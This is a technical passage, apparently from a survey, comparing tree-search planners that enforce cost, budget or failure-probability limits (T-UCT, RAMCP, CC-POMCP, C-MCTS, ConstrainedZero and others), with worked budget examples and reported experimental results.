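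Zhang and colleagues offer a more cautious variant, W-MCTS, which adds a safety margin to each CVaR estimate and shrinks the margin as visits accumulate. Its guarantee holds with probability at least $1-2/T^2-2e^{-2\varepsilon_0^2}$, where $T$ is the number of simulations and $\varepsilon_0$ sets the initial size of the margin. More simulations do not reduce the last term, so with $\varepsilon_0=1$ this bound stays below 73 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent requires $\varepsilon_0$ above 1.6.

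In simulated driving, over 30 runs in each of four traffic scenarios, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 0.30 and 0.33 for CVaR-MCTS and between 0.24 and 0.27 for W-MCTS. It was between 0.70 and 0.72 for ordinary MCTS and between 0.56 and 0.59 for the C-MCTS algorithm of Parthasarathy and colleagues. The two new methods had both the lowest costs and the highest rewards, so their caution did not make them drive slowly.

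The reported costs don't make clear whether the two new methods kept to the limit. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20 steps of a run, but report costs on a scale from 0 to 1. If those costs are totals for a run, every method stayed far below 4, including ordinary MCTS, which ignores cost. If they are averages per step, both new methods exceeded the limit of 0.2 in all four scenarios.

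## Keeping track of the remaining budget

A tree search plans afresh before every action, so it needs an up-to-date limit each time. If the travel agent has spent 400 dollars on a hotel and the next search still starts from 1,000, the trip may end up costing 1,400. The natural remedy is to subtract what the agent has spent. If the model discounts later costs, the planner also divides by the discount factor, because the next step becomes the new starting point:

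$$d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

Here $d_t$ is the remaining budget before step $t$ and $c_t$ is the cost of that step. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) prove that this update enforces the limit if the environment and the policy are both deterministic and the planner takes only actions that fit within the remaining budget. They also show that the guarantee fails when either is random, because the limit applies to an average and the planner must therefore also deduct from the budget for bad outcomes that it risked but that did not occur.

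### A gamble with a limit of 0.5

An example based on one by Kurečka and colleagues shows what goes wrong. The limit on expected cost is 0.5. The agent's first action costs nothing and leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the unlucky state, every continuation costs 1. In the lucky state, the agent can either stop at no cost or make a purchase that costs 1 and earns a reward of 1.

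The unlucky state contributes $0.5\times 1=0.5$ to the average cost, which uses up the whole limit. The remaining budget after the lucky outcome is therefore 0, even though the agent has spent nothing. A planner that only subtracts what it has spent still has a budget of 0.5 there and makes the purchase half the time. Its expected cost is $0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 1=0.75$, and three-quarters of its runs cost 1.

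After the unlucky outcome, the correct budget is 1, twice the original limit. In general, the budgets that follow the possible outcomes may differ, but together with the immediate cost they must not average more than the present budget:

$$d_t\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[c_t+\gamma_c\,d_{t+1}\right]$$

Budgets of 0 and 1 satisfy this, since $0.5\times 0+0.5\times 1=0.5$. The correct update therefore raises the budget in the runs that go badly, and half of all runs still cost 1. A company with a cap of 500 dollars would get a 1,000-dollar bill for half of its trips. The agent would spend nothing on the other trips, because the expensive ones alone bring the average to 500 dollars.

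### Objections to averaging over other outcomes

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses an early version of this puzzle, which Haviv published in 1996. A process enters one of two branches with equal probability, and the expected share of time in bad states may be at most 12.5 per cent. On one branch, the process spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. On the other, the agent would prefer an option that earns 20 per step, with the process in bad states 10 per cent of the time. That option is within the limit on its own, but it brings the average over both branches to 15 per cent. The agent must therefore choose an option that earns 10, even though it can no longer enter the other branch.

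The same averaging can also make a budget far too generous. In another example by Chong and colleagues, a person is allowed to be broke at most 30 per cent of the time on average and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the best policy for a winner is to squander the money, because winning is so rare that a winner's behaviour hardly affects the average. Similarly, a branch that occurs in one run out of 100 can incur a cost of 100 and add only 1 to the expected cost.

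Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) call such behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They describe a rover that can take either of two tunnels. Tunnel A promises more reward but has a 50 per cent chance of containing rocks, which would cause damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5. A sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time reports rocks in tunnel A, which raises the tunnel's expected cost to 8. The best policy under the average limit still enters tunnel A, because the expected cost is only 2 when the sensor reports no rocks, and the two cases average 5.

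If the rover replanned with a limit of 5 after the bad report, it would choose tunnel B. This choice is safer but contradicts the plan that brought the rover there. In a simplified version of the problem, Ho and colleagues show that a rover that approaches tunnel A and then replans earns less than one that heads for tunnel B from the start.

Their remedy requires the expected future cost to fit within the remaining budget after every possible history. The remaining budget is the original limit minus the cost already incurred. In the gamble, the requirement rules out the first action, because the unlucky state would need a budget of 1 and only 0.5 would remain. Subtraction is therefore sound if the planner also rejects any action that might lead to a state where the expected future cost exceeds the remaining budget. Even then, a single run can exceed the limit, because the expected cost averages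 over facts hidden from the agent, such as whether the rocks are there.

### How Threshold UCT works

Kurečka and colleagues keep the ordinary limit on expected cost and try to track the remaining budget correctly. Their algorithm, Threshold UCT (T-UCT), stores a *Pareto curve* at every node, which gives the highest expected reward the agent can earn from there for each level of expected future cost. In the earlier example, the corners of the curve are booking nothing, the 800-dollar itinerary (reward 0.6), and the 1,600-dollar itinerary (reward 1.0). Straight lines join the corners because the agent can choose between options at random, so the search needs to store only the corners.

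To act under a limit of 1,000 dollars, T-UCT finds the corners with costs just below and just above the limit. It then chooses randomly between the two corresponding actions, with probabilities that make the average cost equal the limit. This again means taking the expensive itinerary with probability 0.25.

If every corner of the curve is over the cost limit, the search picks the action with the lowest expected cost. If every corner is within the limit, it picks the action with the highest reward. Unlike CC-POMCP, T-UCT does not have to find the right multiplier first, because the curve contains the whole trade-off between reward and cost.

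During the search, T-UCT gives rarely tried actions a bonus that raises their estimated reward and lowers their estimated cost. It also adds a point with zero cost and zero reward to the curve of each new node, because a zero-cost way forward may exist even if the first rollout did not find one. This optimism encourages exploration but can leave costs underestimated if the search stops early.

After each simulation, the search updates the curves from the new node back to the root. For an action $a$ with immediate cost $c$ and reward $r$, and a single discount factor $\gamma$, the new curve is

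$$P(a)=\operatorname{prune}\left(\sum_{s}\hat{p}_s\left[\gamma P_s+(c,r)\right]\right).$$

Here $\hat{p}_s$ is the estimated probability of outcome $s$, and $P_s$ is the curve at the node it leads to. The sum covers every combination of one point from each outcome's curve, and "prune" removes any point that a mixture of the others beats. The node's own curve comes from merging the curves of all its actions and pruning again.

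In the gamble, the lucky state has corners $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with cost first, and the unlucky state has the single point $(1,0)$. Averaging them gives corners $(0.5,0)$ and $(1,0.5)$ for the first action. A limit of 0.5 selects the point $(0.5,0)$, which combines a cost of 0 after the lucky outcome with a cost of 1 after the unlucky one. T-UCT correctly takes these two costs as the next budgets.

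If the agent has just chosen between two actions at random, T-UCT first replaces the limit with the expected cost of the action it drew. When the draw selects the 1,600-dollar itinerary, for example, the budget for that trip rises from 1,000 dollars to 1,600. Let $d$ be the result of this step, $c_s$ the planned future cost after outcome $s$, and $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ the lowest and highest costs on the action's curve. The next budget $d'$ then depends on where $d$ lies:

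- **Within the curve**, $d'=c_s$. With a limit of 0.7 in the gamble, the budget is 0.4 after the lucky outcome and 1 after the unlucky one.
- **Above the curve**, the agent apparently has more budget than it can use. T-UCT keeps the surplus in case its cost estimates are too low, and sets $d'=c_s+(d-c_{\max})\dfrac{B-c_s}{\bar{c}+\gamma_c B-c_{\max}}$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average immediate cost and $B$ is an upper bound on the total cost of a run. With a limit of 1.2 and $B=2$, both outcomes get a budget of 1.2.
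- **Below the curve**, even the cheapest plan is too expensive. T-UCT charges the whole shortfall to the outcome that occurred, with $d'=c_s-\dfrac{c_{\min}-d}{\hat{p}_s\gamma_c}$. With a limit of 0.3, the budgets are −0.4 and 0.6, which average only 0.1.

Brahmanage and Kumar propose a simpler update that reserves the minimum future cost of each outcome and adds the same surplus to all of them. In the gamble, it also gives budgets of 0 and 1 for a limit of 0.5. For a limit of 0.7, it gives 0.2 and 1.2, but the agent can't use the extra 0.2 in the unlucky state. T-UCT gives budgets of 0.4 and 1 and earns an average reward of 0.2, twice as much as the simpler rule. The simpler rule needs only estimates of minimum cost, which a planner can learn without considering reward.

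T-UCT has a proven bound on its expected cost. If some policy meets the limit $d$, then for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is an $n$ such that T-UCT has an expected cost of at most $d+\varepsilon$ when it runs $n$ simulations before each action. The proof shows that, with enough simulations, the estimated probabilities are very likely to be close to the true ones. The budget updates then keep the average cost near the limit, and the small chance of bad estimates adds little to that average.

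The theorem gives no formula for $n$ and does not establish that the policy earns the best possible reward. The proof also relies on UCT trying each action a minimum number of times, which grows with the logarithm of the number of visits to its node. Ignoring constants, 1,000 simulations would guarantee about seven tries of a neglected action at the root, two at the next level and fewer than one below that. Kurečka and colleagues tested T-UCT on tasks that lasted 100 or 200 steps.

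### RAMCP and its growing budget

Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) designed RAMCP (Risk-Aware POMCP) in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* for a chance constraint, under which the total payoff may fall below a threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. RAMCP first explores the tree with ordinary UCT, which seeks high payoff and ignores the constraint. It then solves a linear program that sets the probability of taking each explored branch to maximize average payoff while satisfying the constraint. In the version that Kurečka and colleagues tested, the linear program limits expected cost instead.

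The linear program can use only the branches that the search has found. If the safest branch has a low estimated reward, the search may rarely or never visit it, leaving the program with poor data about it or none.

The original RAMCP does have a useful safeguard. It starts with an upper bound of 1 on the probability of failure and lowers the bound only as simulations find histories that reach the payoff threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the bound is $u$ after the first search, the rest of the run fails with probability at most $\max\{u,\alpha\}$. The algorithm can therefore report that it has not found an acceptable policy, which T-UCT's asymptotic theorem does not provide for.

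The budget update causes more trouble. RAMCP rightly takes the next budget for each outcome from the linear program's solution, but Kurečka and colleagues found that the new budgets can average more than the old one. For example, if both outcomes of a fair gamble receive 0.6 from a budget of 0.3, the average budget doubles, and five such steps would turn 0.3 into 9.6. They report that this often happened in their Manhattan tests, where costs are easy to underestimate, and that RAMCP then in effect did not enforce the constraint. Novotný, who helped design RAMCP, is a co-author of this criticism.

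The published RAMCP algorithm can also stop enforcing the constraint. When the search has found no path that reaches the payoff threshold, the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimated payoff and sets the allowed probability of failure to 1. It leaves that probability at 1 for the rest of the run, even if a later search finds a safe path.

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which introduces a successor to RAMCP, reports that RAMCP had high failure rates on larger tasks. In one maze where the limit on the probability of failure was 0, RAMCP failed in 65 per cent of runs. On another task, with a limit of 5 per cent, it failed in 23 per cent. The paper attributes these failures to RAMCP being too slow to find a competitive solution in the time allowed.

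### The flaw in CC-POMCP's update

CC-POMCP charges its budget for actions that it might have drawn but did not. When it draws action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, the algorithm that Lee and colleagues list sets

$$d'=\frac{d-\pi(a)\,\bar{c}^{\,\text{now}}_a-\sum_{a'\ne a}\pi(a')\,\bar{c}_{a'}}{\gamma\,\pi(a)},$$

where $\bar{c}^{\,\text{now}}_a$ is the average immediate cost of the action and $\bar{c}_{a'}$ is the average total future cost of each alternative. In the earlier two-action example, the limit was 0.25 and the agent bought the non-refundable fare, which costs 1, with probability 0.25. If it draws the safe action, the new budget is $(0.25-0.75\times 0-0.25\times 1)/0.75=0$, which is correct.

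The formula has no term for the outcome that follows the action. In the gamble, the agent has only one first action, which costs nothing, so the budget stays at 0.5 after either result. Kurečka and colleagues identify this flaw, which produces the expected cost of 0.75. The agent also cannot meet the budget of 0.5 in the unlucky state, where the cost must be 1.

The main text of the CC-POMCP paper instead sets the new budget to the expected cost recorded at the tree node the agent has reached. With exact values for the best policy, this would give the correct budgets of 0 and 1 in the gamble, but Lee and colleagues note that such values are available only after infinitely many simulations.

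### Comparing the three planners

Kurečka and colleagues tested T-UCT, CC-POMCP and RAMCP on three tasks. In Avoid, a robot collects gold in a grid maze. If it steps on a trap, it has a fixed probability of being destroyed, which ends the run with a cost of 1. In SoftAvoid, each trap instead adds a small fixed cost and the robot carries on. In Manhattan, a vehicle drives among 250 junctions with travel times based on real traffic data and can accept or decline requests for maintenance. It receives a reward of 1 for each completed request and incurs a cost of 0.1 if it arrives late.

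The small mazes had 6 by 6 tiles and the large ones 25 by 25. Varying the maps, cost limits and other settings gave 1,144 configurations with small mazes, 2,304 with large mazes and 600 in Manhattan, each run 300 times. A configuration satisfied the limit in the *mean* sense if its average cost over the 300 runs was at or below the limit. It satisfied the limit in the *weak* sense if a statistical test at the 5 per cent level rejected the hypothesis that the true average was more than 0.05 above the limit.

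The table gives the percentage of configurations satisfied at the longest time limit, with the mean criterion first and the weak one second. The last column gives the average number of simulations per step for T-UCT, CC-POMCP and RAMCP, in that order.

| Task | T-UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP | Simulations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small | 78 / 87 | 59 / 64 | 69 / 79 | 705 / 2,298 / 7,006 |
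| Avoid, large | 76 / 94 | 77 / 94 | 40 / 59 | 1,017 / 2,634 / 1,378 |
| SoftAvoid, small | 96 / 99 | 92 / 97 | 70 / 90 | 574 / 2,117 / 5,812 |
| SoftAvoid, large | 81 / 100 | 91 / 100 | 52 / 67 | 1,042 / 2,587 / 1,458 |
| Manhattan | 75 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 25 / 45 | 387 / 349 / 427 |

CC-POMCP looks at least as safe as T-UCT on the larger tasks, largely because it did very little. In Manhattan, it declined almost all requests, and T-UCT earned up to ten times as much reward. RAMCP met the limit far less often than T-UCT, even though it used more computing time, including more than twice as much on the small Avoid mazes. In most configurations where both met the limit, they earned about the same reward.

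T-UCT scores lower on the mean criterion partly because it is designed to use exactly the full budget. A planner whose true average cost equals the limit will average slightly above it in about half of all tests. On the large SoftAvoid mazes, T-UCT's mean score fell from 86 to 81 per cent as it received more time, while its weak score stayed at 100.

Both criteria are lenient for a hard constraint. The average cost in Avoid is the share of runs in which a trap destroys the robot, so a limit of 0.15 allows the loss of 15 robots in every 100 runs. Even with a limit of 0, a planner that lost one robot in 50 runs would usually pass the weak test.

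T-UCT runs fewer simulations in a given time because updating whole curves is slow, which matters when time is short. On the large Avoid mazes with the shortest time limit, T-UCT ran 283 simulations per step and satisfied 78 per cent of configurations in the weak sense, while CC-POMCP ran 584 and satisfied 92 per cent. In Manhattan, about 93 simulations were enough for T-UCT to satisfy 97 per cent, but even 93 is more than a language model agent typically runs.

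### A budget for each run

A per-run limit needs simpler accounting. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints under which the running total may never exceed the budget $B$ at any step of any run, apart from runs of probability zero. The planner adds each actual cost to a total $\bar{c}$ and treats that total as part of the state. The actions it may take in state $s$ are

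$$\{a:\ \mathbb{P}\left(\bar{c}+c(s,a)\le B\right)=1\}.$$

Under this rule, the budget stays the same after good luck and never increases after bad luck. Suppose the travel agent has 600 dollars left and finds a fare of 580 dollars that might rise to 650 before it pays. The rule doesn't allow the purchase, however unlikely the increase is. To apply the rule, the planner must know the highest possible price, which it can't get from an average over simulations. A payment tool that refuses any charge above a stated maximum would provide that price.

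Looking one step ahead is not enough. The first action in the gamble costs nothing, so the rule allows it under a limit of 0.5. But in the unlucky state every action costs 1, so the rule bars them all. The search has to pass information about such dead ends back up the tree and bar the actions that might lead to them. McMahan and Zhu prove that dead ends cannot occur if an action with zero cost is always available. Stopping to ask the traveller could be such an action, as long as waiting never costs money.

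McMahan and Zhu also prove that the best policy for an expected-cost or chance constraint can exceed a per-run limit by an arbitrarily large amount. Tightening the average limit until every run complies can produce a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best one that meets the per-run limit. An average limit often requires the planner to choose at random, for example between an affordable trip and an expensive one, but random choices bring no advantage under a per-run limit.

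Choosing the best purchases under a cap is NP-hard, however, because it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With two separate budgets, even finding a plan that meets both is NP-hard in general. A single budget is manageable if costs come in coarse units. For example, if costs are in whole dollars and there are no refunds, a cap of $1,000 allows at most 1,001 different totals.

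Work on training agents uses the same idea. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) adds a "remaining damage budget" to the state, which counts how much more damage the agent can suffer before it breaks the constraint. *Sauté RL* requires the remaining budget to stay at or above zero at every step. Because the policy can observe the budget, it can learn to act more carefully as the budget runs low and can work with budgets of different sizes.

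A per-run limit may also be impossible to meet. In Haviv's example, half of all runs enter the branch where the process spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states, so no policy can keep every run below 12.5 per cent. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the agent's decisions can affect. For the travel agent, the company would have to decide beforehand whether a hotel night forced by a cancelled flight counts towards the 1,000 dollars.

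## Pruning branches predicted to break the limit

A search that keeps every run within a limit has to detect dead ends before the agent reaches them. One way is to predict the future cost of each action and remove any branch whose predicted total exceeds the limit. This depends on accurate predictions. Lee and colleagues' baseline blocked actions based on a few noisy rollouts, and their rover mostly moved at random. Later methods train a cost predictor in advance, or remove a branch only after a simulation has found a violation in it.

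### How C-MCTS prunes

C-MCTS, an algorithm by Parthasarathy and colleagues, needs two simulators of the task. The search uses a fast, inaccurate simulator while the agent is running. An accurate simulator, which is too slow to use at that stage, trains a safety critic before deployment. The critic predicts the total future cost of taking a given action in a given state.

The critic is an ensemble of neural networks trained separately on the same task. Each is trained by temporal difference learning, which adjusts its prediction towards the cost of the next step plus its own prediction for the steps after that. The resulting estimates vary less than rollout totals, which include the effects of every chance event until the end of the run. C-MCTS uses the mean of the networks' outputs as the predicted cost and their standard deviation as a measure of disagreement. Disagreement tends to be high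 in situations that were rare in training, and a tree search reaches many of these because it tries so many actions.

Selection, simulation and backpropagation work as in ordinary MCTS. Only expansion is different. When a simulation reaches a leaf $t$ steps below the root, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. For every action $a$ available at the leaf, it computes the ensemble's mean predicted cost $\hat{Q}(s_t,a)$ and the standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}_a$.
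2. It sets aside every action with $\hat{\sigma}_a>\sigma_{\max}$, because it does not trust those predictions.
3. It adds up the cost of the path from the root, $C_{\text{path}}=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{i}c(s_i,a_i)$.
4. Among the actions with trusted predictions, it marks as unsafe those with $C_{\text{path}}+\gamma^{t}\hat{Q}(s_t,a)>d$.
5. It expands the tree with every action that it has not marked as unsafe.

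Suppose the travel agent has a limit of 1,000 dollars and the path to the leaf includes a 400-dollar hotel. There is no discounting, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is 100 dollars.

| Option | Predicted further cost | Standard deviation | Predicted total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 550 | 20 | 950 | Expanded |
| Direct flight | 700 | 30 | 1,100 | Pruned |
| Flight with an unfamiliar airline | 900 | 200 | 1,300 | Expanded |

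C-MCTS expands the unfamiliar airline even though it has the highest predicted total. The prediction was too uncertain for the cost comparison in step 4, so the algorithm never marks the airline as unsafe. The search prunes only where the networks agree, as Parthasarathy and colleagues confirm in their text. The published pseudocode calls the actions with trusted predictions "feasible", which might wrongly suggest that the search blocks the rest.

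On a Rocksample grid with 8 rocks, C-MCTS exceeded the cost limit on average over 100 runs when the threshold $\sigma_{\max}$ was 0.1. At 0.5, it stayed within the limit and had far fewer violations. The lower threshold discarded most of the critic's predictions, so the search had little basis for pruning.

For a hard constraint, it would be more natural to block actions with high disagreement, or to add some multiple of $\hat{\sigma}_a$ to their predicted cost. However, blocking at a threshold of 0.1 would have removed most of the tree.

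The algorithm has three other gaps that matter for a strict limit. It counts costs only from the root, which is the agent's present state, so the agent must subtract any earlier costs from $d$. The rollouts don't use the critic, so the reward estimate for a permitted action may include reward from later forbidden actions. Finally, the critic predicts an average cost, so a branch can escape pruning even if many of the runs through it would exceed the limit.

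### Training the critic

A critic trained only on safe runs would learn little about the situations it must detect. Parthasarathy and colleagues therefore run the agent in the accurate simulator under a series of different cost penalties. The runs range from reckless to cautious, and together they cover the states that matter most, where the choice of action decides whether the expected cost ends up above or below the limit. They then train the critic on these runs, test the agent in the accurate simulator, and repeat the process until the agent's average cost meets the limit.

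They argue that this loop must eventually produce a safe agent. If the critic underestimates the cost of a branch, the agent enters it during training and incurs the real cost. That cost becomes training data, so the next critic no longer underestimates the branch. Overestimates cause the search to prune good branches, which lowers reward but does not break the limit.

The argument is only a proof sketch, and it assumes that retraining corrects the errors in the data without creating new ones elsewhere, which neural networks do not guarantee. Retraining is also less likely to correct the mistake of pruning a safe branch, because the agent gathers no more evidence about a branch once the search has pruned it. Lee and colleagues raised this objection to blocking.

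### C-MCTS on Rocksample

Parthasarathy and colleagues compared C-MCTS with plain MCTS, which used the best fixed penalty on cost, and with CC-MCP, their name for CC-POMCP applied to an ordinary CMDP. The rover earned 10 points for each good rock and for leaving the grid on the right, and lost 10 for each bad rock. The cost limit was again 1, but only sensor measurements counted towards it.

Over 100 runs on each of three grids, C-MCTS kept its average cost just below the limit and had the fewest violations. Plain MCTS earned similar rewards but broke the limit many times, as mentioned earlier. CC-MCP was conservative on average and earned lower rewards, but its costs varied widely with the starting layout.

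The methods differed most in how much they searched. The table shows how many simulations each method used and the discounted reward it earned.

| Grid | CC-MCP simulations | CC-MCP reward | C-MCTS simulations | C-MCTS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5, 7 rocks | 1,048,576 | 13.72 | 1,024 | 13.93 |
| 7 by 7, 8 rocks | 1,048,576 | 9.83 | 1,024 | 11.00 |
| 11 by 11, 11 rocks | 1,048,576 | 5.26 | 1,024 | 7.14 |

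On a 15 by 15 grid with 15 rocks, C-MCTS earned 14.29 with only 256 simulations, and CC-MCP never earned that much. Pruning makes the tree narrower, so the same number of simulations explores it more deeply. C-MCTS also has no multiplier to tune during the search.

These counts leave out the computation needed to train the critic and to run the networks at every expansion. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times because their code was in Python and the CC-MCP code was in C++. Even 256 simulations is several times as many as a language model agent typically runs.

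The agent's costs after deployment also depended on the quality of the planner during training. When the planner looked only a short way ahead, the critic learned the costs of a poor policy, and the deployed agent exceeded the limit. Training with a longer horizon let the agent operate closer to the limit.

Zhang and colleagues reported that C-MCTS did worse than their own methods in driving tests. This is weak evidence about C-MCTS because it is unclear which algorithm they ran. They attribute the safety critic to Lee and colleagues, whose algorithm doesn't have one.

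### When the simulators are wrong

The second test environment, Safe Gridworld, is an 8 by 8 grid with a goal in the top right corner and a group of unsafe squares on the way. The cost limit is 0, so the agent may never enter an unsafe square. In the top row, wind pushes the agent down one square with a probability of 0.3. The fast simulator leaves out the wind, while the training simulator includes it but sets the probability slightly too low, at 0.25.

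C-MCTS ran 512 simulations per search and had no constraint violations in 100 runs, because it always went up the two right-hand columns. CC-MCP ran about a million simulations and still sometimes took the windy route along the top, where it had violations. The experiment did not compare either method with plain MCTS.

The critic had learned about the wind from the accurate simulator, while CC-MCP planned with a model that had no wind. The experiment therefore shows the value of learning costs from a better simulator more than the value of pruning. A hundred runs without a violation are also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 3 per cent.

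On Rocksample, Parthasarathy and colleagues made the training simulator inaccurate by overstating how well the rover's sensor works. They tested two levels of mismatch, with maximum prediction errors of 11.7 and 32.5 per cent. The agent was safer with the smaller error. With the larger one, it violated the limit because the critic had learned to overestimate the sensor's reliability. The ensemble would not reveal this problem, since networks trained on the same wrong simulator can all make the same wrong prediction.

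One response is to plan for a range of possible environments. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) do this in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* by modifying the backpropagation step of MCTS to allow for errors in the simulator's transitions and rewards. They prove that the error in the root's estimated value shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ simulations, about as fast as in standard MCTS. Their method protects reward against simulator errors but does not enforce a separate limit on cost.

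For an agent that books travel, an accurate simulator would have to be something like a copy of the booking sites, with realistic fares and conditions. It would also need to include rare events, such as a fare that changes during payment, because the critic cannot learn the cost of an event that never occurs in training.

### Predicting the probability of failure

C-MCTS predicts an average cost, which suits an expected-cost constraint, while *ConstrainedZero* predicts the probability that a run will fail, which suits a chance constraint. Its agent plans over beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states it might be in. A neural network takes a belief and outputs an estimate of future reward, a probability for each action, and the probability of failure from that point on.

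Training alternates between running the tree search and retraining the network on the results. When a run fails, every step before the failure gets the label "failure", so the network can learn which early decisions lead to failure later.

During the search, suppose an action has an immediate failure probability of $p$ and the network predicts a failure probability of $p'$ afterwards. The combined estimate is

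$$p+w(1-p)\,p',$$

where $w$ is a weight of at most 1 for later failures. With $w=1$, $p=0.01$ and $p'=0.02$, the estimate is 0.0298. A smaller $w$ understates the risk over the whole run. The search averages these estimates over its simulations to get $F(a)$, the estimated failure probability of action $a$, and selects only actions with $F(a)$ at or below a threshold.

That threshold changes as the search runs. Each node starts with the target $\Delta_0$, say 1 per cent, and updates its own threshold $\Delta$ after each visit:

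$$\Delta\leftarrow\begin{cases}\Delta+\eta(1-\Delta_0) & \text{if } F(a)>\Delta\\ \Delta-\eta\Delta_0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. With a target of 1 per cent, each increase is 99 times as large as each decrease. They balance when the estimate exceeds the threshold on about one visit in 100. The rule thus controls how often the search encounters actions that look too risky, which differs from how often the agent fails.

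The algorithm keeps $\Delta$ between the lowest and highest $F(a)$ among the actions it has tried, so at least one action is always available. If the least risky action has an estimated failure probability of 20 per cent, the threshold rises to 20 per cent and the search permits that action. The threshold that the search applies is also never below $\Delta_0$, so adaptation can loosen the constraint but cannot make it stricter than the target.

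*ConstrainedZero* reports tests on three tasks. Failure means stopping outside the goal in LightDark, a near mid-air collision in the aircraft task, and any leak in carbon storage. The table gives the failure rate and average reward over 100 runs, with each task's target at the top. Rewards are comparable only within a column.

| Version | LightDark (1%) | Aircraft (1%) | Carbon storage (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
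| ConstrainedZero | 1% / 13.07 | 0% / −0.74 | 5% / 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66% / 27.47 | 3% / −1.00 | 69% / 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1% / 1.86 | 32% / 0.00 | 100% / 6.87 |
| Network's action probabilities, no search | 1% / 12.88 | 0% / −0.86 | 6% / 2.45 |

The full method reached its target on every task, and using the network's action probabilities alone came close to the full method's results. However, one failure in 100 runs is weak evidence for a 1 per cent failure rate, since it is also compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent.

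The results for the fixed threshold are surprising, because that threshold is never looser than the adapted one. *ConstrainedZero* attributes them to the fixed version's inability to respond to the outcomes of its actions. A more specific cause may be the formula for choosing actions, which multiplies an action's score by 1 if the action is within the threshold and by 0 otherwise. When no action is within the threshold, every score is 0 and the risk estimates no longer affect the choice. The adapted threshold avoids this because it always lets the least risky action keep its score. The fixed version also trained its network on runs with this problem, which may have made its results worse.

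Kurečka and colleagues note that ConstrainedZero does not keep track of risk from earlier chance events. Each new search starts from the full risk target. An agent that took a fresh 1 per cent risk at each of 20 steps would fail in about 18 per cent of runs. The threshold rule does not prevent this build-up of risk, though the network may learn to predict it because it trains on complete runs.

### Deleting an action after one bad sample

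Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the error of a network like ConstrainedZero's is unknown when real data differ from simulated data. Their own search checks each belief it samples, without a failure predictor, and deletes an action as soon as one of them violates the condition.

Under every belief the agent could reach within the planning horizon, the probability that it is in a safe state must be at least $\delta$. The search represents each belief by 500 particles, each a guess at the true state. With $\delta=1$, a single unsafe particle violates the condition.

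As a simulation moves down the tree, it checks each new belief twice, once after the action and again after the observation that follows. If either check fails, the search deletes the action and everything below it, then tries another action from the same node. It also removes the deleted branch from the records above. For a node with $n$ visits and total reward $S$, deleting an action with $n_a$ visits and average reward $\bar{q}_a$ gives

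$$n\leftarrow n-n_a,\qquad S\leftarrow S-n_a\,\bar{q}_a.$$

The search then carries the change up to the root, replacing the node's old contribution to each ancestor with the new one.

Suppose the travel agent's first step is to hold a seat. In 12 simulations it then asked for approval, for an average reward of 0.5. In 8 others it paid immediately, for an average of 0.9. Holding the seat therefore has an average value of $(12\times 0.5+8\times 0.9)/20=0.66$. The next simulation shows that the fare is non-refundable, so the search deletes the immediate payment. It then repairs the average by removing the rewards from that payment, which lowers the value of holding the seat to 0.5. If a different first step is worth 0.6, the search now prefers it. Without the repair, the search would have chosen to hold the seat because the average still included rewards from the deleted payment.

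This method is safe at any stopping time, in a limited sense, whereas CC-POMCP has to converge first. The search checks every belief before adding it to the tree, so whenever it stops, every action in the tree, including the later ones in the plan, has satisfied the condition in all its sampled outcomes. Because the condition must hold with probability 1, one bad sample disproves it, and the search does not need an accurate estimate of how often violations occur.

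The benefit is clearest in short searches. In a version of LightDark with a cliff and a pit, Zhitnikov and Indelman ran 15 simulations per search, fewer than a typical language model agent uses. Their method had no collisions in 70 runs, while a version of CC-POMCP for continuous spaces had 16. It also earned less reward, averaging −115 compared with −76.

In another task, a robot vacuum cleaner had to reach an exit without entering a forbidden area. Neither method had a collision in 70 runs of up to 50 steps, but the baseline stayed as far from the area as it could and never reached the exit. Zhitnikov and Indelman attribute the failure to the baseline's averaging, which makes any route near the forbidden area look bad if some of the actions available along it are unsafe, even though the agent would never take them.

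### What the anytime guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the outcomes the search sampled. An outcome with a 5 per cent probability fails to appear in 15 independent samples about 46 per cent of the time. If the missed outcome is a violation, the action stays in the tree.

The check before the observation reduces this problem because the belief at that stage averages over everything the agent might observe next, including observations the search has not sampled. Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that if this belief falls below $\delta$, at least one possible observation must also lead to a belief below $\delta$. Even if the belief passes the check, some observations may still lead to beliefs below $\delta$.

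They tested how much it mattered on a task in which a robot pushes a puck towards a goal while keeping itself and the puck out of a forbidden edge area. They ran each setting 20 times, with 1,500 simulations per search.

| Required probability of safety ($\delta$) | Check before observation | Runs without a collision | Runs reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 30% | 85% |
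| 0.7 | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | No | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | No | 20% | 90% |

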